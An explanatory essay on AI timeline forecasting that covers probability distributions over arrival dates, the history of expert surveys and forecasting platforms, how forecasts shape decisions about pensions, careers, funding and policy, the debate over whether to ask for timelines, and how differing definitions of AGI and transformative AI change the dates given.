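# Why forecasters ask for AI timelines, and the problem of turning them into a single number

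## What is an AI timeline, and what would a complete answer look like?

An AI timeline is a person's view of when artificial intelligence with a specified level of capability will arrive. Some people mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across most cognitive work. Others mean transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or superintelligence, which would far surpass people. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the phrase to mean the time left before AI has truly transformative effects on the world. Funders, researchers, officials and people choosing a career ask one another about timelines because many of their plans are useful only if they are finished before such AI arrives.

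People usually answer the question "what are your timelines?" with a year or a short span of years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reported that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in an October 2026 magazine interview that AGI could arrive within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. A reader cannot tell from this whether Hassabis thinks arrival by 2029 is nearly certain, about as likely as not, or merely possible, or what chance he gives to later dates such as 2035 or 2060. Someone deciding whether to start a six-year project needs those probabilities, and a complete answer would give them as a probability distribution over dates.

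### An invented forecaster

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Roughly, someone with a credence of 50% that AGI will exist by the end of 2036 would accept either side of an even bet on it. A timeline is a set of these credences, one for each date, such as the end of 2027 or the end of 2028. The credences can rise or stay level for later dates but can't fall, since anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2031.

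Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about the number of years until the event follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 and a sigma of 1. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and aren't based on evidence about AI. "Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the forecaster's uncertainty is expressed in ratios. For example, a wait of less than half the median (under 5 years) is as likely as a wait of more than double the median (over 20 years), at about 24% each. Sigma sets the spread. With a sigma of 1, each standard deviation multiplies or divides the wait by about 2.7. A lognormal distribution suits AI timelines because it puts no probability on the past and has a long tail of late dates.

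The chance that the event has happened within *t* years is Φ(ln(*t*/10)), where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the cumulative function of the standard bell curve. Some values:

| Years from now | Chance that the event has happened by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2.8 | 10% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 36 | 90% |
| 50 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

A line through these points is the *cumulative distribution*, which gives the probability that the event has happened by each date. It starts near zero, climbs most steeply in the first decade, and then levels off towards 100%. The *density* is the slope of that line, or the probability per unit of time. It rises quickly to a peak of about 6.6% a year shortly before year four, then falls more slowly, to about 4% a year at year ten and 0.7% a year at year thirty. The area under the density curve between two dates is the probability that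 the event happens between them.

The other common terms can all be read from these two curves. The *median* is the time at which the cumulative curve crosses 50%, here 10 years. The *mode* is the peak of the density, here about 3.7 years, and the forecaster gives only a 16% chance that the event will have happened by then. The *mean* is the average of all possible waiting times, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is about 16.5 years, because small chances of very long waits pull it up. The *80% interval* runs from the 10% point to the 90% point, here from 2.8 to 36 years after the end of 2026, or from 2029 to about 2063. The forecaster gives a 10% chance that the event will happen earlier and a 10% chance that it will happen later.

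So far the forecaster is sure that the event will happen some day, but many people are not. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an unrelated catastrophe or a permanent ban as ways in which AGI might never come. Suppose the forecaster puts 10% on "never" and spreads the other 90% in the same shape as before. The cumulative curve now levels off at 90%. The median moves only from 10 to about 11.5 years, but the 80% interval no longer has an upper end, because the curve approaches 90% without reaching it. The post points out that any weight on "never" also makes the mean infinite or undefined, so the forecaster can only average over the cases in which AGI does arrive. It suggests that most people who name a number of years probably mean the median.

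A complete answer also needs the date on which the person gave it. If five years pass without the event and the forecaster learns nothing else, ruling out those years and rescaling the remaining probabilities moves the median from 10 years after the starting point to about 13.6 years after it. The forecaster now names a later year, even though the original beliefs were consistent.

A full reply to the everyday question therefore states the event and how to test for it, the conditions the forecaster assumes (for instance, that no government halts the work), the probability curve, including any chance that the event never happens, and the date of the forecast. Ord's own answer comes close. The event is AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were at odds with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038, which Ord described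 to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 as "my 50% confidence number". The 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years. Real beliefs need not follow a textbook formula, and Ord's don't fit a lognormal distribution. The median wait is about four times the early end of the interval, and the late end is about eight times the median wait, whereas in a lognormal distribution the two ratios would be equal.

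### Where the practice came from

People have made dated predictions about machine intelligence for as long as the field has existed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites 19 surveys and a count by the research project AI Impacts, which found around 1,300 public predictions of varying quality by 2018. In the earliest of the surveys, from 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Almost all of them expected human-level computing to take more than twenty years, according to the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). AI Impacts' table of surveys lists a median of fifty years for Michie's survey, or 2022, but no probabilities. The first entry in the table with years for 10%, 50% and 90% probabilities is a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, and those years were 2020, 2040 and 2075.

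Asking for several points on the curve then became normal. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that their median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the largest series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent for each milestone. The spread in such surveys combines each respondent's own uncertainty with disagreement between respondents, and the two are easy to confuse. People who are each very sure of a different decade can produce the same pooled curve as people who all share the same broad uncertainty.

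Forecasting platforms let anyone submit a probability curve and revise it. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* has been open since August 2020. In a copy of the page from February 2025, nearly 1,500 forecasters had a combined median of April 2030, with the middle half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. They put 1.7% on dates after 2199, a figure that combines "extremely late" with "never". By October 2026, the median was November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Over those twenty months, the median moved by only seven months, but the middle half narrowed from about eleven and a half years to about eight and a half, a larger change that the median alone doesn't show.

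Private exercises are less well documented. Ord ran one in 2017 with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre concerned with humanity's long-run prospects, and described it in a comment under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had accused Open Philanthropy and its Oxford allies of holding timelines that were far too long and basing their funding on them. In the same thread, William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that by 2017 a couple of leading safety researchers had begun to argue for five-year timelines, and that DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had frightened people.

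Ord asked eight participants to draw cumulative curves for AGI without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of these is 2034, which was then 17 years away. Ord calls that figure robust, and removing any one of the eight does leave it unchanged. The mean is about 2041 because of the two late answers. The procedure suited its purpose, because drawing a curve makes people say what they think about the tails as well as the middle, and drawing it alone keeps them from being swayed by the most confident person in the room. However, Ord's comment gives only the medians, which show how much the eight disagreed but not how unsure each of them was. The three people whose median was 2034 may have drawn very different curves.

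### From a belief to a published year

Information can be lost at every step between a forecaster's belief and a published year, starting with which event the year refers to. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists several things that people are timing when they talk about timelines, including a system with particular capabilities, the moment AI takes over AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and human extinction. A year quoted without its event could refer to any of these. Conditions get lost too, sometimes because the forecasters themselves did not state them clearly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had not been clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. It decided to forecast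 from then on what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

The belief may also be less precise than any curve. A commenter under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compared their own medians with those of two other forecasters, then looked again and withdrew the comparison, remarking that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". Such a person will still give a number when asked, but readers can't tell from the number how loosely they held it.

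Survey analysts also choose a wording, collect two or three points from each respondent, fit a smooth curve to the points and merge the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents to the Expert Survey typed figures into text boxes and never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to them. The research group Epoch AI, which used fitted curves to fill gaps in published forecasts, warned that the results would misstate the respondents' beliefs in some important ways. After these steps, the answers of thousands of respondents to the 2023 round appear in the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) as a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

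Forecasters who start from a mathematical model must decide how much to trust it. One member of the AI Futures Project thought the group's model was too confident, so they lowered its probability of a coding milestone by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Forecasters must also decide how much to defer to other people. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* usually states probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone, so that people don't defer to each other in circles. When they do defer, their distribution is somewhat wider and its median is later. The same person can therefore give two different honest numbers, and listeners rarely learn which one they have heard.

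Asked to reduce the curve to a single number, the invented forecaster could truthfully answer 3.7, 10 or 16.5 years, depending on whether the questioner wanted the mode, the median or the mean. More information can be lost in publication, when a title omits a forecast's conditions and probabilities. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in the title of their November 2026 post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that the "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of AI improving AI, looked set to happen in 2027 after all. In the post itself, they forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

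## Why do people ask for a personal forecast at all?

People who ask about timelines may be deciding something as small as a monthly pension contribution or as large as a foundation's budget. Several people and organisations have publicly explained how a forecast factored into their decisions.

### Plans with a deadline

Saving for retirement makes sense only if money will still be useful decades from now. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, then in his late twenties, explained why he was paying nothing into his 401(k), the usual American workplace pension. He thought the long-term risk of catastrophe was substantial, and he didn't want his money out of reach. *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a memoir by a Londoner who posts as tobyj, takes its title from a conversation at a party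 in 2022. A researcher in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, mentioned that everyone at work took the smallest pension they could because they doubted they would need it.

A probability lets people choose an amount between saving fully for retirement and saving very little. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* proposes that savers estimate the chance that transformative AI won't arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would save if they didn't expect it. The invented forecaster with a median of 10 years gives a 24% chance that AI takes more than 20 years. If this forecaster were 20 years from retirement, they would save about a quarter of the usual amount. Someone who treated the median as a deadline would save nothing. The rule is crude, since it assumes that savings will be useless once such AI exists. One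 commenter under tobyj's memoir pointed out that Americans can often withdraw their retirement money early, so saving reduces their flexibility less than they may think.

Degrees raise the same problem for younger people. Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, left because she feared she would not live long enough to graduate. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* also quotes Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate, who reasoned that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at college takes a year off a short career. In 2025, Jurković thought AGI was maybe four years away. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, said it was extremely unlikely to arrive within five years. A student deciding whether to leave would want to know which forecast to believe.

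Some of these choices depend less on timelines than people assume. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, a 2023 forum post, concedes that a doctorate done purely to build skills looks worse if timelines are very short. But many careers in AI safety don't require a doctorate, and many people would find one too hard or a poor fit regardless of when AGI arrives.

For a whole career, the calculation has more parts. Benjamin Todd described it in a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, the career-advice charity that Todd co-founded. Todd considers three scenarios:

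- AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030.
- Bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
- Current methods run out, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

If AGI arrives early, work done now is especially valuable, because few people are working on the risks and the world is unprepared. But a person who has spent ten years rising through government may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Todd therefore advises most young people to plan for dates somewhat later than the earliest plausible ones, even though this risks acting too late. Established people have less to gain from further preparation and can concentrate on the early dates. To strike this balance, people need some probability for each scenario.

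Researchers face a similar choice between quick and slow projects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, contrasts foundational research, which could take many years to produce results, with "anytime" measures that a developer can apply whenever they are needed. The paper treats a wide range of dates as plausible, including some before 2030, and concludes that developers of the most advanced AI need an anytime approach in place. This conclusion holds for any forecast in which the early dates are too likely to ignore.

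### Deciding where money goes

In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority for the funder Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser had done a short study of the evidence on timelines to inform the decision. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. His detailed definition gave three ways for AI to qualify as transformative, one of which was being able to do the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at a similar cost.

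Karnofsky was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would arrive at a probability of 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. He gave no median, and Open Philanthropy didn't need one to make its decision. Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that philanthropy often works by slowly building up organisations and fields of research, so even 20 years is urgent for a philanthropist. If the chance of transformative AI in that time had been negligible, Open Philanthropy would still have worked on AI risk but would have given it a lower priority. At 10%, the stakes seemed large enough to make up for the likelihood that transformative AI wouldn't arrive within 20 years.

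The forecast also affected what seemed worth funding. Karnofsky had previously given weight to the argument that early technical work on safety would be wasted because future AI would be so different from the AI of the day. That argument was weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years.

Little of the evidence for the 10% was public. Expert surveys suggested a similar figure, but Karnofsky suspected that the respondents had answered without much thought, and he learned little from trends in computing power. He relied more on many undocumented conversations about which problems AI research had yet to solve, especially with three young researchers who were also friends. None of these problems clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky acknowledged that outsiders could not check this and did not expect to convince them, but he listed findings that would have lowered his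 estimate. These included a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems, lower odds from the three advisers, and surveys with a much later date for a 10% chance. For comparison, he gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

In 2022, another funder, the Future Fund, offered prizes for analysis that changed its AGI forecast. The fund, a philanthropy tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put the chance of AGI by January 2043 at 20%. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved the figure down to 10% or up to 45%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. The fund expected better answers to change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars, and it tied the largest prizes to large movements because these would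 have clearer consequences for its work. FTX then filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay out. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 for six essays, and also asked about the probability of AGI by 2043.

Organisations also use forecasts to decide how to allocate staff time. In 2025, 80,000 Hours redirected its efforts towards AI, partly because its staff had come to think AGI was plausible by 2030, which most of them would not have predicted five years earlier. It planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. One reader replied that if transformative AI were five years away, specialists in nuclear war and pandemics would need to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. The staff agreed that this work remained important but still thought their own next efforts should go to AI.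 People who accept the same date can disagree about what to do because they have different skills, audiences and values.

### Policy priorities

Some policies depend on timelines much more than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends continued investment in innovation whenever people expect AGI to arrive. Governments can adjust their workforce policies once they see effects on jobs, and should base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do. The report also recommends choosing in advance some events that would require governments to rethink plans that assume AGI will arrive late, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. A government that follows this advice needs good monitoring and a range of dates to prepare for more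 than a best guess.

Timelines can matter more for deciding which politicians to influence than for deciding which policies to adopt. In the discussion under Elmore's *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), the commenter OscarD wrote that people who plan to specialise in influencing one US party should lean towards the Republicans if they expect transformative AI by January 2029, when the current presidential term ends. If they expect it later, the Democrats have about an even chance of holding the presidency, and specialising in them could make more sense. David Manheim commented that if the world is heading for 90% unemployment, it needs the same policies whether that is five years away or seven.

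### Why they want a number, and whose number it is

A person can accept an argument for early AGI and still not know how much weight to give it against the arguments for late AGI. To give a number, the person has to decide. Beckstead's 20% drew on a statistical starting point of 8% by 2036, the belief that computers will eventually do whatever brains can do, and expected progress in hardware and algorithms. It also reflected great uncertainty about how much computing power AGI needs, a question Ajeya Cotra had studied in a report. Recent AI systems impressed Beckstead too, though not enough to expect AGI within a few years. No formula combines these considerations into 20%. Beckstead chose the weights, and someone else who had read the same material might have reached 10% or 40%. Beckstead and colleagues described their figures as fair betting odds.

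Numbers also help people find out whether they disagree. Under Elmore's post, Vasco Grilo quoted a podcast conversation between the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in which Erdil chose a specific event to forecast, economic growth of more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Erdil guessed that Barnett's was 15 or 20. Two people who say only that they expect AI to transform the economy might never notice a gap that large. The RAND report attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to differing definitions, but finds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

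However, the numbers don't explain the gap. Another commenter argued that most models of AI timelines depend on a few assumptions, such as whether AI can rapidly improve its own software, and that forecasters would do better to investigate those than to refine the resulting date. This is a good reason to follow up with a question about assumptions, but less of a reason to skip the date, since comparing dates is a quick way to discover that two people's assumptions differ.

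A forecast with a date also puts the forecaster on record, so a person who wrote down 20% last year can't easily pretend to have believed 50% all along. Marcus's statement about the next five years can be compared with what has happened by 2030. Grilo offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, while admitting that such bets would not work with people who expect doom or utopia soon after AGI. Friends and colleagues can also hold people to their forecasts long before anyone knows whether they were right. The staff of 80,000 Hours were grateful to people who had urged them to check whether their plans matched their beliefs about timelines.

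### Fashion and allegiance

Some people ask without a decision in mind. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post on LessWrong, calls it fashionable both to ask about timelines and to have something to say in response. It suggests that only a small fraction of those who state a timeline have worked one out for themselves, and that the rest repeat the views of perhaps ten people. If so, someone who hears the same date from twenty acquaintances may take it for twenty independent pieces of evidence and become far too sure of it. Groups whose members talk mostly to one another may also converge on a date for no good reason. The post offers no data on how common this is. As an easy remedy, it recommends that people who give a timeline name whoever they are deferring to, and that people who ask for one also ask how the other person arrived at it.

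A timeline can also signal which side a person is on. Ord, writing for Forethought, summarises Helen Toner's essay on what "short" and "long" timelines meant before ChatGPT. People with "short" timelines expected AGI in around 10 to 20 years and thought that preparation should start now. People with "long" timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next 30 years and thought it premature to work on controlling advanced AI. Claiming either label therefore also meant taking a position on whether AI safety work was worthwhile. The numbers have since changed so much that many prominent defenders of "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

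At an AI governance event that tobyj hosted in London in June 2023, guests arriving stuck notes on a wall chart to show their estimates of the years until AGI and the probability of catastrophe. The largest cluster was at about 20 years and 25%, and the second largest at about 7 years and 75%. The chart was meant to start conversations. Each guest could see where the others had put their notes, so the clusters are poor evidence of what guests would have answered in private.

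### The case against asking

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. In *Enough about AI timelines*, posted on a forum for effective altruists in April 2025, Elmore argued that the risk of catastrophe had been too high and too close for at least two years, and that it was time to work on solutions. In Elmore's view, a good plan should succeed on many timelines, and someone who changes strategy whenever a company releases a better model probably has too fragile a plan and should look for a sturdier one. Elmore suspected that people enjoy discussing timelines because it feels like a game and they want to have the right answer, and argued that the talk frightens newcomers without helping them act.

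There is some evidence for the fear, all of it from personal accounts. By February 2023, tobyj was waking up most mornings with a vague sense of doom, and listed reading post after post about timelines as one possible cause, along with rapid progress in AI, the winter, an anxious temperament and uncertain funding. A commenter under *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* sought counselling after their timelines shortened by about 20 years in a few months, and compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis. The same commenter also changed careers to work on AI, threw more parties and redirected their donations, so the forecast was useful to them as well as distressing.

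Elmore's main example of bad planning was people who abandon projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which are usually worse. They assume that work finished after their median year won't count, and they overlook the good a project can do before it peaks. Elmore had met people who considered a PhD "ruled out", even though doctoral students can do useful work before they graduate.

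The most popular reply, by the commenter tlevin, agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but blamed how they use forecasts rather than forecasting itself. tlevin argued that planning around a whole distribution leads to more robust choices and perhaps less anxiety. Under the invented forecaster's distribution, for example, a 12-year project would finish two years after the median but still has a 43% chance of finishing before AGI arrives. Someone who knows the whole distribution can weigh that 43% against the alternatives, rather than dropping the project because of the median alone.

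In tlevin's view, narrower estimates would also help with several decisions. If the current US administration will make the most important choices about AI, campaigners need a different political strategy. If the people making those choices will still remember what others said in 2025, public communication is more valuable. Philanthropists need to know whether to spend now or later, and prospective graduate students need to know whether they can be away from the main work on AI while they study. Technical safety research on today's models is more valuable if the most powerful models will resemble them.

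Even Elmore's campaign may depend on dates. One reader cited the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most. Elmore replied that PauseAI gains influence by using it and that the public needs time to get used to the idea. If Shulman is right, campaigners need to know roughly when the critical period will come, whereas on Elmore's view they should start at once on any timeline.

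### When an answer is worth having

Decision theory has a standard test for such disputes, called the *value of information*. A forecast is worth asking for if some plausible answer would change the choice and the expected improvement outweighs the time and money spent asking.

Suppose a funder can support either a six-year project, worth 10 units if it finishes before AGI arrives and nothing otherwise, or a quick project worth 4 units in any case. The long project is better if its chance of finishing in time is above 40%. The funder puts that chance at 70%, so the long project's expected value is 7. Before choosing, the funder can consult a forecaster whose estimate the funder would adopt. There is an 80% chance that the forecaster will say 80%, and the funder will keep the long project, with an expected value of 8. There is a 20% chance that the forecaster will say 30%, and the funder will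 switch to the quick project, worth 4. The expected value with the forecast is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, so the forecast is worth 0.2 units. If the only possible answers were 60% and 80%, the forecast would be worth nothing, because the funder would choose the long project either way.

The Future Fund applied a version of this test when it set its prizes. It put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 60% and offered a prize for lowering that estimate to 30%. It offered none for raising it, because it listed no higher figure that would significantly alter its thinking. Karnofsky considered whether to wait, and went ahead because he thought his estimate was very unlikely to fall below 10% without at least another 6 to 12 months of investigation or new information.

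The test gives different results for different people. Elmore would campaign for a pause on almost any timeline, and partly for that reason endorses none. A well-informed forecast could be very useful to a student who would leave university if AGI were three years away but stay if it were fifteen. A forecast from an acquaintance repeating a date the student has already heard is much less useful, because it should hardly change the student's beliefs.

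The test also shows how precise an answer needs to be. Neel Nanda, another commenter under Elmore's post, thought that the difference between 2, 5, 20 and many more years affects decisions, but that finer distinctions often don't. Nanda added that the evidence is so weak that people can do little more than give each of those possibilities a decent probability and adjust the weights a bit. Todd agreed in the comments that nobody should revise their plans from month to month, but thought that timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider their plans.

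## The arrival of what, and under what conditions?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a report on AI timelines with a median of about 2050. Yudkowsky later wrote a post citing it as a prime example of Open Philanthropy's bad timelines, describing it as a forecast that AGI was thirty years away. In a December 2025 comment on the post, Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra had forecast a different event.

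Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, as measured by economic growth. World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so transformative AI would have to raise growth to 20–30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable. At 20% a year, the economy doubles in just under four years, compared with about 28 years at 2.5%. Cotra called this a very extreme standard, since most economists consider even 6% a year implausible this century. Barnett still thought a median of around 2050 was reasonable for an event this extreme, and gave a personal median of around 2045.

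Barnett's point shows that rapid progress in AI since 2020 hasn't refuted Cotra's forecast. Someone can consistently expect AI to outperform human experts by 2030 and 20% growth to arrive only in the 2040s. But the point doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, who objected to how Open Philanthropy used such forecasts. A funder worried about catastrophe needs to know when AI will become dangerous, which could be long before it sharply raises economic growth.

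### Five events and their dates

"Transformative AI" already had several meanings before Cotra's report. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes a table of them. Karnofsky's 2016 definition required a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A 2018 definition covered any advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, and a 2019 definition required AI to replace people in at least half of economically useful work.

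Forecasters now use other milestones. Two of them, Automated Coder (AC) and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Another is AGI as defined in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey's spring 2026 results.

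| Event | Test | Median given |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's transformative AI | Software that would speed up world growth tenfold, to 20–30% a year | Cotra: 2050; Barnett: about 2045 |
| Ord's transformative AI | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Ord: 2038 |
| AC | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Eli Lifland: mid-2032 |
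| TED-AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Daniel Kokotajlo: 2030 |
| LEAP's AGI | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Experts: 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

All of these medians except Cotra's date from December 2025 to May 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo both belong to the AI Futures Project, which has since moved its forecasts earlier.

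Comparing forecast years without comparing the events they refer to can hide a real disagreement as well as suggest a false one. Lifland's 2032 was for AC, an AI that could do a company's coding, while Kokotajlo's 2030 was for TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A TED-AI could almost certainly also do the coding, so it should arrive no earlier than AC. Kokotajlo therefore expected the harder milestone two years before Lifland expected the easier one, and they disagreed by more than the years suggest.

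The short definitions also leave out details that can affect the date. In the AI Futures Project's model, an AC must do as much coding as an AI company's human programmers would do without AI, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. A TED-AI, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It needn't do all of these jobs at once, but must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power. LEAP's AGI must be commercially available, so LEAP's event would not yet have happened if an AI company had an AC, or even a TED-AI, that it used only internally.

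### Capabilities and their effects

AC, TED-AI and LEAP's AGI are defined by what AI can do. Cotra's event also depends on how the economy would respond, and many economists expect a modest response. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, with robots able to help in any home or factory. In that scenario the economists forecast US growth of about 3.5% a year, a rate the country also reached in the years after the Second World War. An economist with this view could expect extremely capable AI by 2030 and still give Cotra's event almost no chance.

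The comparison is imperfect because Cotra's test assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable, whereas Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. Slow adoption may account for some of the gap between 3.5% and 20%. Other researchers also expect much larger effects. Erdil and Besiroglu, whom the paper cites, gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour exists. Karger and colleagues found that their experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came more from differing beliefs about what very capable AI would do than about how quickly it would arrive. A late date for Cotra's event may therefore reflect a forecaster's views on economics more than their views on AI.

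Ord's event requires both a capability (being able to take over the world) and an effect (doubling the rate of progress). These could happen in different years, in which case the later one sets the date. Elsewhere in the same essay for Forethought, Ord gives a looser list of qualifying changes, which includes AI making half of all people permanently unemployable. The list is joined by "or", so the earliest change would set the date.

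A single forecaster can make the distinction explicit by giving separate forecasts for separate events. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of existing by 2034. His median estimate for the further delay before AI is actually doing half of those jobs is 10 years, because companies have to adopt the technology and regulators may stand in the way. Adding the two medians gives around 2044, although the median of a sum isn't generally the sum of the medians. The later date is more relevant to a worker wondering when most office jobs will disappear.

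Alexander also gives a median of four years between AGI and AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. That is shorter than the 10-year delay in adoption, so Alexander expects that in most cases superhuman AI will arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy.

The gaps between events are uncertain too. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. Someone who took "mid-2032" to mean the arrival of superintelligence could be wrong by a few months or by many years.

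### Is a vague event good enough?

Some forecasters use "AGI" without an exact test. Ord defends them by imagining hikers who see a mountain rising through a cloud and talk about climbing into the cloud and coming out above it. The haze thickens and later thins so gradually that they can't name the moment they entered the cloud, but they were certainly inside it at some point and above it later. Expecting the cloud also helped them prepare, since they roped themselves together for the poor visibility and brought cameras for the view from above.

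Ord compares AGI to a cloud and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Ord argues that such terms, though vague, are useful from a distance but become much less useful close up.

Suppose reasonable people could date the arrival of AGI to any year from 2030 to 2036, depending on their definition. For someone planning in 1990, the definition would change the wait from 40 years to 46, which would hardly affect most decisions. For someone planning in 2028, it would change the wait from two years to eight. A six-year project started then would finish too late under the definition that gives 2030, but with two years to spare under the one that gives 2036.

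People can agree about everything an existing AI system can do and still disagree about whether AGI is in the past or the future. In February 2026, an article in *Nature* argued that the most advanced AI systems of the time should count as AGI. The policy writer Dean Ball had made a similar claim about Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, because it at least met OpenAI's definition, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher than the *Nature* article did. Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, rejected Ball's claim because the model still couldn't do some useful cognitive work, such as running a profitable vending machine.

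Ord's claim about distance holds less generally, because a vague term is harmless from afar only if its possible meanings fall close together compared with the wait, as they do in the example. They can also be decades apart. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for one description of complete automation and 2116 for another. Someone who expects AC in 2030 and Cotra's event in 2060 would mislead a listener by answering "about 2030" to a question about transformative AI, even if they had answered in 2000. Unlike hikers, who can see roughly where a cloud begins and ends, forecasters disagree about how long the transition to very powerful AI will take.

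Forecasters can replace the vague term "AGI" with something more exact. The AI Futures Project now mostly uses milestones such as AC, and keeps "AGI" only as a name for the whole group of them. Cotra also tries to avoid the term, and proposed forecasting a "self-sufficient" population of AI systems instead. If every human suddenly died, these systems and their robots, chip factories and power plants could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. Cotra thought that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

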